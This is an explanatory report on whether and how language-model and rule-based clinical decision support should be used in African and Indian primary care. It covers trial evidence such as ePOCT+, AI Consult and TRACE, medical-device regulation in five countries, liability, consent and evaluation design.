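A language model may suit one task in a clinic and be dangerous for another. A nurse who asks it to find the guideline on childhood vaccines can compare the answer with the printed page. If she asks whether a sick newborn can go home, she may have no way to check the reply, and a mistake could kill the baby. Four tests help to separate such tasks:

1. Can someone on site check the answer? A nurse can recount a child's breaths, but she can't easily check a diagnosis she has never considered.
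2. How bad would an error be, and could staff reverse it? An unnecessary return visit costs a family half a day. A woman who bleeds heavily after giving birth can die within hours.
3. Does the facility have the findings and tests that the advice depends on? "Give iron if the haemoglobin is low" is useless to a dispensary that can't measure haemoglobin.
4. Can staff lawfully act on the advice?

Failing a test doesn't always rule a task out. A nurse in Tanzania isn't allowed to prescribe alone, but a model could still help her prepare a phone call to someone who is.

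WHO's 2019 guideline on digital health supports the legal test. It recommends decision support on mobile devices for "tasks that are already defined within the scope of practice" of the health worker. The guideline predates today's language models, but the condition applies equally to them. The condition conflicts with one of the main hopes for these tools, that they will let workers with little training do more, because a ministry would first have to widen what those workers may do. It is also hard to apply to Kenyan nurses, because officers at their regulator are still asking for a national list of what each grade may do.

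### Matching tasks to facilities

The table below applies the four tests. It is an inference from the studies, not an official standard. Each cell suggests a use and rates the evidence that a language model helps with that task at that level of care. "Moderate" means a trial in working clinics found better records or decisions. "Weak" means the evidence comes from written cases, studies without a comparison group or a different kind of facility, or that a field study found little benefit. No cell is rated "strong", which would require evidence of better results for patients.

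| Task | Community post | Dispensary | Health centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guideline lookup | For tasks CHWs already do. Weak | Yes, showing the source passage. Weak |
| Checking notes | Not with paper records. None found | Yes, with an electronic record. Weak | Yes, with an electronic record. Moderate |
| Danger signs and referral | Fixed rules; model may only add referrals. Weak | Fixed rules; model may only add referrals. Weak |
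| Diagnosis | No; refer. None found | Second opinion after an examination. Weak | Second opinion after an examination. Moderate |
| Choice and dose of treatment | The CHW's fixed protocol only. None found | Fixed rules for doses; model may question the choice. Weak | Fixed rules for doses; model may question the choice. Moderate |
| Dispensing checks | Fixed dose table only. None found | Fixed rules for doses; model for explanations. None found |
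| Long-term disease follow-up | Reminders of visits. None found | Prompts to measure again or call a prescriber. None found | Prompts for overdue tests. Weak |
| Obstetric or newborn emergencies | Refer at once. None found | Practised drill, then refer. None found | Practised drill; model only for looking things up. Weak |

The "moderate" marks are all based on evidence from AI Consult. They are in the last column because Penda's clinics have laboratories and clinical officers, which makes them more like health centres than dispensaries. The evidence comes from doctors' reviews of records, which may overstate the benefit.

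Even guideline lookup is rated only "weak", because most of the evidence comes from written questions. PATH describes SMARThealth GPT, a chatbot that answers maternal health questions from guidelines and is meant to support more than a million of India's community health workers. Clinicians found its answers accurate, but many of the answers needed more information. The clinicians also reviewed it in English, but the health workers would use it in Hindi or Telugu.

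### The hardest cells

A CHW at a community post can see a convulsion or notice that a baby won't feed, but missing a danger sign can be fatal, whereas an unnecessary referral costs a family money and takes a day's travel. In the Nigerian fever test, models rarely missed an emergency completely but often misjudged its urgency. The safest design is therefore to have a fixed list of danger signs trigger a referral whatever the model writes, and to let the model add referrals but never cancel them. The Rwandan study planned by Menon and colleagues could change the mark in this cell, because it compares a model's referral decisions with those of CHWs.

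Diagnosis at a dispensary fails two of the criteria, because the nurse often has nobody to check the answer with and may lack the test that would confirm it. In Kano, where a laboratory was available, the model's advice did not change the share of plans with a missing diagnosis. But a nurse working alone still has to reach a diagnosis, and forbidding the model would still leave her without a colleague to ask. A reasonable limit is to let the model suggest further possible diagnoses and prompt her for missing findings, but not reassure her that a serious illness is absent.

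Following up high blood pressure seems better suited to a model. The nurse can repeat the measurement, and a delay of a week rarely does lasting harm. However, most Tanzanian dispensaries don't stock the medicines, and a nurse there can't prescribe them alone. Often the only useful advice is to measure again and refer the patient to a prescriber. AI Consult did not increase new diagnoses of high blood pressure even in clinics with better supplies.

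For newborn emergencies, the closest evidence comes from public hospitals in Bungoma, western Kenya. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues tested a tablet tool called AIFYA there (*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, 2026). The tool combines a model based on GPT-4 with Kenya's newborn protocols and links each recommendation to the page it relies on. Its calculators work out doses by weight and check that they fall within a set range. Staff must accept, change or reject each recommendation before continuing.

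Newborn specialists reviewed AIFYA's recommendations for 118 cases. They rated 88 correct, 18 safe but incomplete, and 12 incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines. Five citations were wrong, so at least 25 of the 30 flawed recommendations came with a correct citation. A nurse who checked only that the linked page was relevant would have missed most of the flaws.

The specialists also rated four of 40 answers to difficult dosing and fluid questions as incorrect, despite the calculators. Most of the dosing problems involved extremely premature babies. Kuria and colleagues chose cases to cover a range of conditions and difficulty, so errors may be less common in daily use. But a health centre has fewer people to catch an error than a hospital does, and the study had no comparison group. During a resuscitation, staff should follow a drill they have practised and leave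 the tool for later questions.

### Do the least-trained workers gain most?

Researchers disagree about which health workers these tools help most. Some argue that workers with the least training have the most to gain, because they make more mistakes that good advice could correct. Others argue that these workers are the least able to recognise bad advice.

The Lagos study supports the optimistic view, because CHEWs' written answers improved most with ChatGPT's help. Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that AI Consult might do more good where the standard of care is lower, but this is untested.

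In Kano, Abaluck and colleagues found that CHEWs followed good and bad recommendations about equally often, which supports the pessimistic view. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists most. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that users of ASHABot, a chatbot for Indian community health workers, treated its answers as authoritative.

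Both views can be right, depending on how good the advice is. In an invented example, two workers each see 100 patients. The less-trained worker makes 60 faulty plans and the more-trained worker makes 20. A tool suggests the right correction for half of the faulty plans, and both workers accept half of those corrections. The tool also suggests harmful changes to a tenth of the sound plans if it is accurate, and to half of them if it is unreliable. The less-trained worker accepts three-quarters of these harmful changes and the more-trained worker accepts a tenth.

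| Per 100 patients | Less-trained worker | More-trained worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty plans without advice | 60 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 15 | 5 |
| Errors added by the accurate tool | 3 | 1 |
| Faulty plans with the accurate tool | 48 | 16 |
| Errors added by the unreliable tool | 15 | 4 |
| Faulty plans with the unreliable tool | 60 | 19 |

With the accurate tool, the less-trained worker gains three times as much as the better-trained one, even though she accepts most of the harmful advice. With the unreliable tool, she gains nothing. The Kano tool was closer to the unreliable one, since its advice on medicines and tests was unhelpful about as often as it was helpful. Newer models should shift the balance towards the optimistic view. But the table counts all errors equally, and one accepted error that kills a patient could outweigh many small improvements.

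The studies don't settle the matter, because they used different tools, patients and measures. A fairer test would be to give the same advice, including some planted errors, to CHWs, nurses and clinical officers. Until someone runs one, it makes sense to give the least-trained workers tools whose most dangerous steps don't depend on the worker spotting a mistake.

### A guideline as a sequence of checks

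Rule-based tools take those steps out of the model's hands. Many of them build on Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), a guideline from WHO and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, for treating children under five. In outline, the health worker goes through these steps:

1. Look for general danger signs. A child who can't drink or breastfeed, vomits everything, has had convulsions or is unusually drowsy needs urgent referral.
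2. Ask about cough or difficult breathing, diarrhoea, fever and ear problems. Each "yes" leads to more questions and measurements, such as counting breaths.
3. Check every child for malnutrition, anaemia and missed vaccinations.
4. Classify each problem by colour. Pink means urgent referral, yellow means treatment at the clinic and green means care at home.
5. Look up the treatment and dose in a table, and tell the parent when to come back.

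If the two-year-old from the earlier example has no danger signs, his cough and fast breathing count as pneumonia, which is coded yellow, so the nurse gives an antibiotic. Any nurse who records the same findings will reach the same answer, and a supervisor can see which step produced it.

*A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* points out that IMCI relies on clinical signs alone, which don't reliably separate bacterial from viral infections. Staff also skip steps. In Tanzanian facilities without a digital tool, observers saw clinicians check an average of only 26% of 14 major symptoms and signs, according to *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*.

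### What happened with ePOCT+

ePOCT+ turns this kind of sequence into a tablet app for children up to 14. It prompts the health worker for each symptom and measurement, then proposes a diagnosis and treatment, which the worker can override. It also calls for quick tests that IMCI does not use. These include oxygen level, haemoglobin and C-reactive protein (CRP), a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation and can help to show whether a child needs an antibiotic.

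Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, randomised 32 Tanzanian dispensaries and eight health centres to ePOCT+ or usual care. Nurses and clinical officers provided most of the care across the 44,306 consultations. Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, studied nurses at 32 Rwandan health centres without assigning the centres at random. Clinical failure meant a child was neither cured nor better after about a week, or had an unplanned hospital stay.

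| Result | Tanzania: usual care | Tanzania: ePOCT+ | Rwanda: usual care | Rwanda: ePOCT+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antibiotic at first visit | 70.1% | 23.2% | 70.5% | 24.5% |
| Clinical failure | 3.8% | 3.7% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| Referred for admission | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.5% |

These figures cover only consultations that staff completed in the app, about three-quarters of those in the ePOCT+ groups. Even if every child with an incomplete record had received an antibiotic, the tool would have lowered prescribing by 34 percentage points in Tanzania and 37 in Rwanda.

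The Tanzanian trial also gives good evidence that this was safe. Before it began, the researchers set a limit of a 30% relative increase in clinical failure. The adjusted relative risk was 0.97 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.10), well within that limit. Nine children died in the ePOCT+ group and 11 in the usual-care group. The AI Consult trial had no such limit.

The Rwandan results are less reassuring. Hospital stays were about twice as common at centres using ePOCT+ as at the comparison centres. Kulinkina and colleagues suggest that the ePOCT+ centres may have had sicker patients from the start, because when the comparison centres later adopted the tool, hospital stays didn't clearly increase among children whose nurses completed the app. Among all the children followed up at those centres, however, hospital stays rose from 1.05% to 1.47%, an adjusted increase of 32% (95% interval 1% to 73%).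 The tool may have identified more children who needed admission, or the seasons may have differed, but the study can't rule out harm.

Referral advice also helps only if families can follow it. In Rwanda, about one in ten families whose child was referred reported completing the referral.

ePOCT+ did not make staff thorough. In the Tanzanian observation study, clinicians with the tool still checked only 46% of the major signs. They prescribed antibiotics to 37% of the children, compared with 76% without it. The 37% is higher than the main trial's 23%, possibly because observers also saw consultations in which staff did not use the app. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a 2026 review, reports that antibiotic prescribing was appropriate in 82% of the observed cases with the tool and 51% without it.

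Besides the app, facilities in Tanzania received the extra tests, visits from mentors every two or three months, and messages comparing their prescribing with that of other facilities. Tan and colleagues note that tools in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, South Africa and Uganda reduced antibiotic use by less or not at all. A ministry that bought the app without the tests and mentoring might not get the same result as Tanzania.

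Even so, for sick children in dispensaries, a rule-based tool has much better evidence behind it than a language model does, although no trial has compared the two directly. AI Consult had no clear effect on antibiotic prescribing. The rule-based app also works offline, but it covers only the conditions its developers planned for, and staff must enter each finding separately. Some Tanzanian staff had to record the same visit in ePOCT+, an electronic record and a paper log.

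### Letting a model listen and rules decide

A hybrid tool would use a language model for the conversation and fixed rules to identify danger signs and calculate doses. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* argues that fair access to good care will depend on such systems. Two of its four authors work for the Gates Foundation, which paid for the AI Consult trial.

AI Consult is not a hybrid in this sense, because the model itself determines whether a case meets the criteria for a red alert. Korom and colleagues show that its instructions list these criteria, such as an antibiotic for a confirmed viral illness or no rehydration plan for a severely dehydrated child. But the model can misapply an instruction in a way that ordinary software would not.

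Jagga and colleagues have tested a true hybrid, called TRACE, at Noora Health, an Indian non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical messages a month from patients and their families. A model translates each message into English and picks out symptoms, from a list of 184 that clinicians prepared, and details such as the stage of pregnancy. Ordinary software then applies the clinicians' rules. For example, if a woman reports that her baby is moving less, the software treats this as an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

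The team compared TRACE with two simpler designs on 427 real messages, 147 of which clinicians had labelled as emergencies. All three used Gemini-2.5-Flash.

| Design | Emergencies caught, out of 147 | Share of alarms that were real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model decides, using a list of danger signs | 83 | 65% |
| Model decides, using the clinicians' full rules | 123 | 59% |
| TRACE: model finds symptoms, software applies the rules | 119 | 62% |

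Nearly all the improvement came from writing down the clinicians' rules. Taking the final decision away from the model made no measurable difference to accuracy, and TRACE still missed 28 emergencies, or about one in five.

TRACE adds a way to find and fix mistakes. In one missed case, a pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly identified severe high blood pressure, but the rule applied only to women already enrolled as high-risk. A clinician can widen that rule without changing the model. In a false alarm, someone asked about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded that the mother had difficulty breathing. Changing the rules would not fix that, so the software team had to correct how the model reads messages.

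Noora Health began using TRACE in June 2026, and the system has since sorted 152,421 messages. Nurses marked 17.8% of its alarms as false, compared with 38% in the test. The rate may be lower because the test messages were harder than everyday ones, because busy nurses left some false alarms unmarked, or both. If nurses did leave false alarms unmarked, they may also have failed to report some missed emergencies, so it is weak evidence that they reported no more of these than before. The team plans a randomised trial of the whole messaging service.

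Other hybrids have done better on artificial cases. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, made a model work through the guidelines that nurses use to sort telephone calls by urgency. It chose correctly in 95% of 566 invented cases, compared with 47% for a model asked directly. But the researchers designed the cases to test specific guideline questions, so real calls would probably be harder to sort. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports 99% accuracy at following a flowchart in simulated conversations, but in about one case in 20 the right flowchart was not among the system's top three choices.

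None of these tests took place in a dispensary. In a dispensary, a hybrid could turn the nurse's note about the feverish boy into an age, a weight, a breathing rate and a test result, then apply the childhood-illness rules. If the breathing rate were missing, the software could pause until she counted it. TRACE does not yet prompt for missing details. The nurse should also see and confirm the list of findings before the rules run, because the rules cannot account for a danger sign that the model missed.

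## Who approves a tool, and who answers for its mistakes?

Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its scope, so Agweyu and colleagues did not need the board's permission to test an unapproved device in their 2025 trial.

An ethics committee, two counties and the national research commission approved the trial. An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could have recommended stopping. But these approvals covered a research study, and a clinic that uses the same tool in ordinary care may not need any outside approval.

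### When software counts as a medical device

Regulators generally classify a product by what its maker intends it to do. Kenya's definition of a medical device includes software for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, according to *Kenya Medical Device Regulations*, a guide by the consultancy RegDesk. AI Consult comments on diagnoses and treatments, so it seems to fit. Agweyu and colleagues do not say why the board decided otherwise. The most likely reason is that the tool only advises a clinician, who makes the decision.

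Some richer countries have written this exception into their rules. Australia's regulator, the TGA, exempts some decision support from its register of medical products (*Understanding clinical decision support system software regulation*). Singapore's Health Sciences Authority does not count one category of decision support as a device (*Guidelines on Risk Classification*, 2022).

The case for the exception is weak for dispensaries. It rests on clinicians being able to reject bad advice and on lighter rules letting useful tools reach clinics sooner. But Penda's clinicians often let harmful advice into the final note, and a nurse working alone has fewer ways to catch an error. A regulator that relies on the clinician's judgement should ask for evidence that the staff who will use the tool can spot its mistakes.

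Classifying software by purpose also gives makers a reason to word their descriptions carefully. A general chatbot is usually not a medical device, but the same model may become part of one when a company builds it into a tool that checks prescriptions. If the company describes that tool as "information for health workers" instead of a diagnostic aid, it may face lighter rules, even though the nurse reads the same text either way.

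### The rules in five countries

| Country | Rules for medical software | What they mean for a language model tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya | New guideline from the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, April 2026; reports conflict on whether it is final | Would cover AI that helps clinicians make decisions |
| Rwanda | Guidelines in effect since 11 December 2025 | The maker must register it if it counts as a device |
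| Nigeria | Guidelines in effect since 1 July 2024 | Nobody may sell or use it unregistered if it counts as a device |
| South Africa | Licences for companies; registration of products had not begun by November 2025 | The regulator licenses the company but does not yet register the tool |
| Tanzania | Devices come under the Tanzania Medicines and Medical Devices Authority | The supplier should ask for a written ruling |

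Reports conflict on whether Kenya's guideline on medical device software is final. Ouma (2026) described it as a draft on 16 April. Six days later, The Star (2026) reported that the board had published it and now required makers to prove that their software is safe and accurate. In May, however, Ngugi (2026) wrote that the board was still drafting the rules. According to Ngugi, they would cover AI systems that assist clinicians, so the board might now reach a different decision about AI Consult. Makers would have to supply clinical evidence and send the board annual updates.

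Rwanda has the most detailed rules. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) use an international grid to sort software into four categories, with IV the riskiest:

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
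| Not serious | II | I | I |

For example, software that identifies whether a skin growth is cancerous is in category IV, while software that only supplies pictures to help a clinician decide is in category III. A tool that covers several conditions goes into the highest category that applies to any of them. A general adviser for dispensaries would sometimes have to deal with meningitis or severe pneumonia, so it would probably be in category III. Its maker could argue that it only informs care and so belongs in category II. The guidelines are unclear here because the grid includes software that only informs care for such conditions, but the written criteria below the grid leave it out.

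Two assessors review each application. Rwanda FDA aims to process new applications within nine months, and registration lasts five years. A maker must file another application when it changes the algorithm or upgrades the software, and the regulator may then evaluate the tool again. A supplier whose tool runs on a cloud model could face another application and possible re-evaluation every time the model's developer retires a version.

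Nigeria's rule is the broadest. Under NAFDAC's *Guidelines for Registration of Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) in Nigeria* (2024), the ban on unregistered devices covers use as well as import, advertising and sale. A clinic could therefore break the rules by using unregistered software, even if it received the software free.

South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, set out its requirements for AI devices in September 2025 but had not yet started registering individual products. According to Mondaq, a legal publisher, the law prohibits selling an unregistered device only after SAHPRA has called for that type of device to be registered. By November 2025, SAHPRA had not done so for any type. Makers and distributors still need a licence.

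### Rules that fit language models badly

Much of this guidance suits software that answers one narrow question, such as whether an X-ray shows tuberculosis. Rwanda FDA asks makers to report sensitivity, the share of sick people the software correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. A language model that writes a paragraph of advice has no single sensitivity. Its maker would have to choose yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refer a feverish child, and measure the model's sensitivity and specificity on each.

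Under the Kenyan rules, Ngugi reports, developers must show that their training data represent different kinds of patients, and The Star reports that the board wants models trained on Kenyan data. A Nairobi company that builds a tool on a model from OpenAI or Google did not choose the training data and usually can't inspect them. It could instead test the finished tool on Kenyan patients, which would be better evidence of safety. Unless the board accepts such tests as a substitute, only the largest developers could comply.

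Rwanda FDA's guidelines suit these tools better where they cover daily work. Applicants must describe effects on workload, patient flow and alert fatigue, and can use timed observations or simulations as evidence. These requirements would have drawn attention to the longer visits in Penda's first large study.

### What WHO advised in 2024

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) was early international guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in and produce text, images and other data. It is based on six principles that WHO adopted in 2021: protecting people's autonomy, promoting well-being and safety, being transparent, making someone accountable, including everyone fairly, and building systems that are responsive and sustainable.

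Some of WHO's warnings have held up well. It listed automation bias as a risk of using these models for diagnosis, and the Pakistan trial with planted errors later showed how much damage wrong advice can do. It also warned that health systems in poorer countries could come to depend on models that developers update only for richer countries. However, in 2024 WHO considered it unproven that such models could perform a wide range of tasks, and there is no longer any doubt that they can.

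The guidance advises governments, companies and health services but is not legally binding. Its most useful idea for assigning blame is that a tool results from a chain of decisions by several organisations, and early decisions affect everyone further down the chain.

### A wrong dose and four parties

Suppose the two-year-old with pneumonia from the earlier example can be treated at the dispensary, and the nurse asks a tool how much amoxicillin syrup to give him. The tool calculates the volume for the stronger syrup, but she has the weaker one, so the boy gets half the right dose. Two days later he is struggling to breathe and needs hospital care.

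Kenya's courts follow the common law. To win a negligence claim, the family would generally have to show that someone owed the boy a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable person in that role, and caused the harm by doing so. Causation could be difficult to prove, because some pneumonia is viral and some children get worse even on the correct dose.

| Party | What it controlled | What could count against it |
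| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | The dose she gave | She did not compare the reply with the label on the bottle |
| Facility, or the county that runs it | The choice of tool, training and supervision | It gave her no training or pressed her to follow the tool |
| Supplier of the tool | The design, testing and warnings | The reply gave a volume without stating the syrup's strength |
| Developer of the model | The underlying model and its terms of use | It knew of a dosing fault and did not warn the supplier |

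The nurse is the most exposed to liability. In the Kenyan trial, the treating clinicians kept full responsibility for their patients, and most suppliers are likely to want the same terms. Those terms are fairer when the tool's reply states the medicine's strength, which she can check against the bottle, than when it gives only a number of millilitres. In Tanzania, she could also face legal trouble for prescribing alone, even if the tool's advice was correct.

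An employer is usually liable for its staff's negligence at work, so the family may have a better claim against the facility or county, which has more money than the nurse. The facility can also be at fault itself. For example, a manager who ranks staff by how many alerts they clear would struggle to argue that the nurse should have been more sceptical.

The supplier's responsibility depends partly on whether the regulator decided that the tool is a medical device. Rwanda FDA requires applicants to set acceptable thresholds for their performance measures in advance, which would give a court a standard for judging the tool. If the regulator decides that a tool is not a device, there may be no such standard. A charity that provides the tool free may also have no contract with the clinic.

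The model's developer is the hardest party to hold responsible, because it is usually in another country, sells a general product, and leaves medical testing to its customers. The case for holding it responsible is stronger if it helped to build the tool, as OpenAI did when it gave Penda technical advice.

Device rules mostly cover who must register a tool and report problems with it. They don't set how these four parties should divide the cost of the boy's care. Until legislators or courts decide that, the best place to settle it is the contract between the supplier and the health service. Rwanda FDA already requires researchers who test a device to have local insurance for participants, and a ministry could require similar cover for routine use.

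The family would also need a record of what the nurse saw, including the version of the model, because set-up errors do happen. During the Kenyan trial, a mistake in the record system gave some officers in the control arm access to AI Consult, which led to 45 protocol violations. The same records could be used against staff if a nurse rejects correct advice and the patient dies, since they would show that she had received it.

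### Consent, names and where the notes go

Patients in the Kenyan trial gave written consent, and researchers told them that their clinician might use an AI tool. Getting written consent would be hard in a dispensary where a nurse sees 70 patients a day. A notice on the wall and a sentence from the nurse would be more practical. But consent means little unless the patient can refuse, so the nurse needs a way to turn off an automatic check for a single visit.

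AI Consult removed names, contact details and national identity numbers from each note before sending it to the model. This lowers the risk to patients but doesn't always make them anonymous. A community of 5,000 people might include about two dozen women aged 43, and a note saying that one of them is pregnant with twins would probably identify her. Free text is a particular problem because a nurse may write that the patient is the headteacher's daughter.

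Kenya may also restrict where the data go. Paulyne Wairimu, who leads the board's work on medical devices, told The Star that developers must show that data will be stored in Kenya and not shared with third parties. A strict reading would rule out sending notes to an outside company's model. A clinic would then need a model that the supplier hosts in Kenya or one that runs on a phone, and phone models make more mistakes. A looser reading would allow a foreign server to process anonymous text without keeping it.

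### Chatbots on staff phones

Many health workers probably don't wait for an approved tool. PATH reports that over half of clinicians in well-resourced settings use AI tools, but that much less is known about clinicians in poorer countries. That figure may not hold in dispensaries, where staff have different phones, data costs and workloads.

Informal use bypasses nearly all the safeguards described above. Nobody removes the patient's name, supplies the national guideline or keeps a record for an investigation. Most participants in the Lagos study pasted their research questions into ChatGPT unchanged. A nurse who did the same with a patient's message could send the patient's name and phone number to a foreign company.

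A ban on ordinary chatbots would be hard to enforce and could make staff hide their use. A facility could instead tell staff never to enter names, phone numbers or photographs of records, to check every dose against the printed guideline, and to write in the notes when a chatbot influenced a decision. It should also survey staff anonymously about how often they use one. If half of them already do, a new tool should be compared with care that includes an ordinary chatbot rather than with care without AI.

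### Horizon1000

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, which may be the largest test of these rules. They committed US$50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the surrounding communities by 2028 (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). The programme starts in Rwanda. Bill Gates said it would later expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria (Cullinan, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, 2026).

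The budget works out at $50,000 per clinic. At AI Consult's cost of four cents per patient, a dispensary with 40 patients a day would spend only about $400 a year on the model. Power, internet access, devices and training are likely to cost much more. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, points out that earlier technology projects struggled once their first funding ran out. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, which funds work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, warned at the launch that many African clinics lack internet access and some lack electricity.

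Public reports show little progress so far. Particle.news' *Gates Foundation and OpenAI Launch $50 Million Horizon1000*, an aggregator's summary, describes Rwanda as beginning tests in more than 50 clinics. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the 1,000 clinics as a plan in July 2026, when Gates visited the country, and gave no figure for how many had started.

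OpenAI announced the programme without naming an approval route, a level of harm that would stop it, or a party responsible for injuries. It promised to learn openly and to judge success by whether care improves. Under Rwanda's software guidelines, which had taken effect six weeks earlier, the approval route should depend on what each tool does. Software that helps with diagnosis, one of the programme's aims, probably counts as a medical device, while software that only transcribes notes or books appointments may not. The partners could settle the question by publishing Rwanda FDA's decision on each tool.

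In allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), Gates warns that bringing AI to Africa only after richer countries have benefited would deepen health inequality. This is a serious argument, because delaying a tool that works leads to avoidable deaths. But it requires evidence that the tool works, and the only large trial of a language model in African primary care did not show that patients recovered better.

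### When the funder also pays for the evidence

The Gates Foundation paid for that trial, supports PATH's network of more than 60 institutions working on these tools, and is helping to fund the tools' introduction. In September 2026, it committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI for health workers, farmers and teachers, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026). *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA* (Rinaldi, 2026) also reports a $200 million partnership with Anthropic.

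In Rwanda, the foundation has pledged up to $7.5 million to a national centre for expanding the use of AI. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (2026) reports that it will also support the growth of the government's Health Intelligence Centre, where validation is one of the AI laboratory's four main jobs. If that laboratory assesses tools from Horizon1000, the foundation will have supported both the tools and the organisation that checks them. WHO's 2024 guidance also had a foundation employee in its expert group and another among its outside reviewers, although WHO judged that none of the declared interests was significant.

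This does not mean the results are biased. The foundation's own trial reported no significant benefit on its main measure, which is some evidence that the researchers were free to publish an unwelcome result. A funder is more likely to influence which studies are done at all. When simulations suggested that detecting a modest benefit would require far more patients, Agweyu and colleagues decided with "relevant stakeholders" not to extend the trial, because of cost and logistics.

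Horizon1000 could supply those patients. Mateen said a large enough trial would need about 139,000 visits, which 50 clinics each seeing 40 people a day would reach in 14 weeks. Rwanda could choose at random which clinics get the tools first and compare them with those still waiting. Randomising whole clinics would require more than 139,000 patients, and following them up would still be expensive. But the foundation has already committed far more to introducing AI than such a study is likely to cost, and it could give the money for the study to a research body outside the programme.

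## What should be shown before deployment, and watched after it?

Detecting a modest benefit to patients takes a trial with tens of thousands of people. Cheaper tests can show much sooner that a tool isn't ready for such a trial. The table lists five stages in order. No regulator requires this sequence, and the stopping points are suggestions based on the studies so far.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it misses | What should stop progress |
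| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local written cases | Wrong facts, weak local language, treatments the facility can't give | Poor notes; how staff react | The model keeps an emergency patient at the dispensary |
| Silent running on real notes | Errors caused by messy notes, excessive alerts, breakdowns | Facts nobody wrote down; how staff react | Dangerous replies in more than 1% of a random sample |
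| Supervised use, with a physician re-examining each patient | Whether advice improves the worker's plan | Rare harm; habits that form over months | No fall in serious errors, or staff accept bad advice as readily as good |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better or worse | Rare harm; later versions of the model | The trial can't rule out more harm than the agreed limit |
| Monitored rollout | Rare harm, and changes over time | Causes, unless facilities start in random order | The switch-off rules at the end of this section |

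### Before patients depend on the tool

The staff who will use the tool should write the test cases, in the language they will use with it, and leave some incomplete. Reviewers should count dangerous errors as well as averaging the scores, and should add up what the advice would cost. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that in 200 cases the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those the physicians chose.

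A single overall score can hide this kind of problem. PATH describes a study by Intelehealth, an Indian telemedicine organisation, in which 20 clinicians worked through written cases with and without a model. Diagnostic accuracy improved by 12% with the model, but clinicians without it did better at recommending tests, advice and referrals. Some of the model's suggestions were suited to ideal conditions rather than those in rural India.

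In silent running, the software sends real notes to the model but staff don't see its replies. Ten dispensaries with 40 patients a day would produce 8,000 notes in four working weeks, and at AI Consult's four cents per patient the model would cost $320. Doctors can't read 8,000 replies, so they should read random samples of the warnings and of the green ticks. If 1% of the ticked plans are dangerous, a random sample of 300 ticks has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Someone also has to read urgent warnings the same day, because it would be wrong to store a correct warning about a sick child and do nothing.

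The 1% limit is strict enough that the button version of AI Consult would have failed it, since reviewers had major (if often debatable) safety concerns about 2.5% of its replies. But 9% of the clinicians' own first notes carried a risk of severe harm. A ministry could reasonably accept a higher limit for a tool that catches many of those errors, though it should first see evidence that staff act on the warnings.

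That evidence comes from supervised use, as in the Kano study. The Kano tool would not have advanced past this stage. Because the physician decides the treatment, researchers could also plant errors in some of the advice without exposing patients to them, and directly measure how often nurses or CHEWs notice.

### How many patients a trial needs

The answer depends mostly on how rare the outcome is and how small a difference matters. For each arm, the standard formula is:

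*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate of the outcome without the tool and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of an 80% chance of detecting the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂ if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

For a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, the part in square brackets is 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so *n* is about 2,316 patients per arm. This assumes that patients' results are independent, but one clinician's patients tend to have similar results, so Agweyu and colleagues multiplied *n* by 1.5, a correction called the design effect. They also expected to lose 10% of patients, so the result is divided by 0.9. The two arms together then need about 7,700 patients. The trial planned for 9,000, or 100 clinical officers with about 90 patients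 each.

| Difference to detect | Rates | Patients in both arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment failure halves | 2% to 1% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure falls by a quarter | 2% to 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Deaths and hospital admissions fall by a fifth | 0.35% to 0.28% | 335,000 |

A trial to detect the effect in the last row would need about 100,000 patients in each arm, before allowances for clustering and loss. The effect in the middle row is close to the Kenyan trial's best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. That trial would have needed nearly four times as many patients as it enrolled to confirm an effect of that size.

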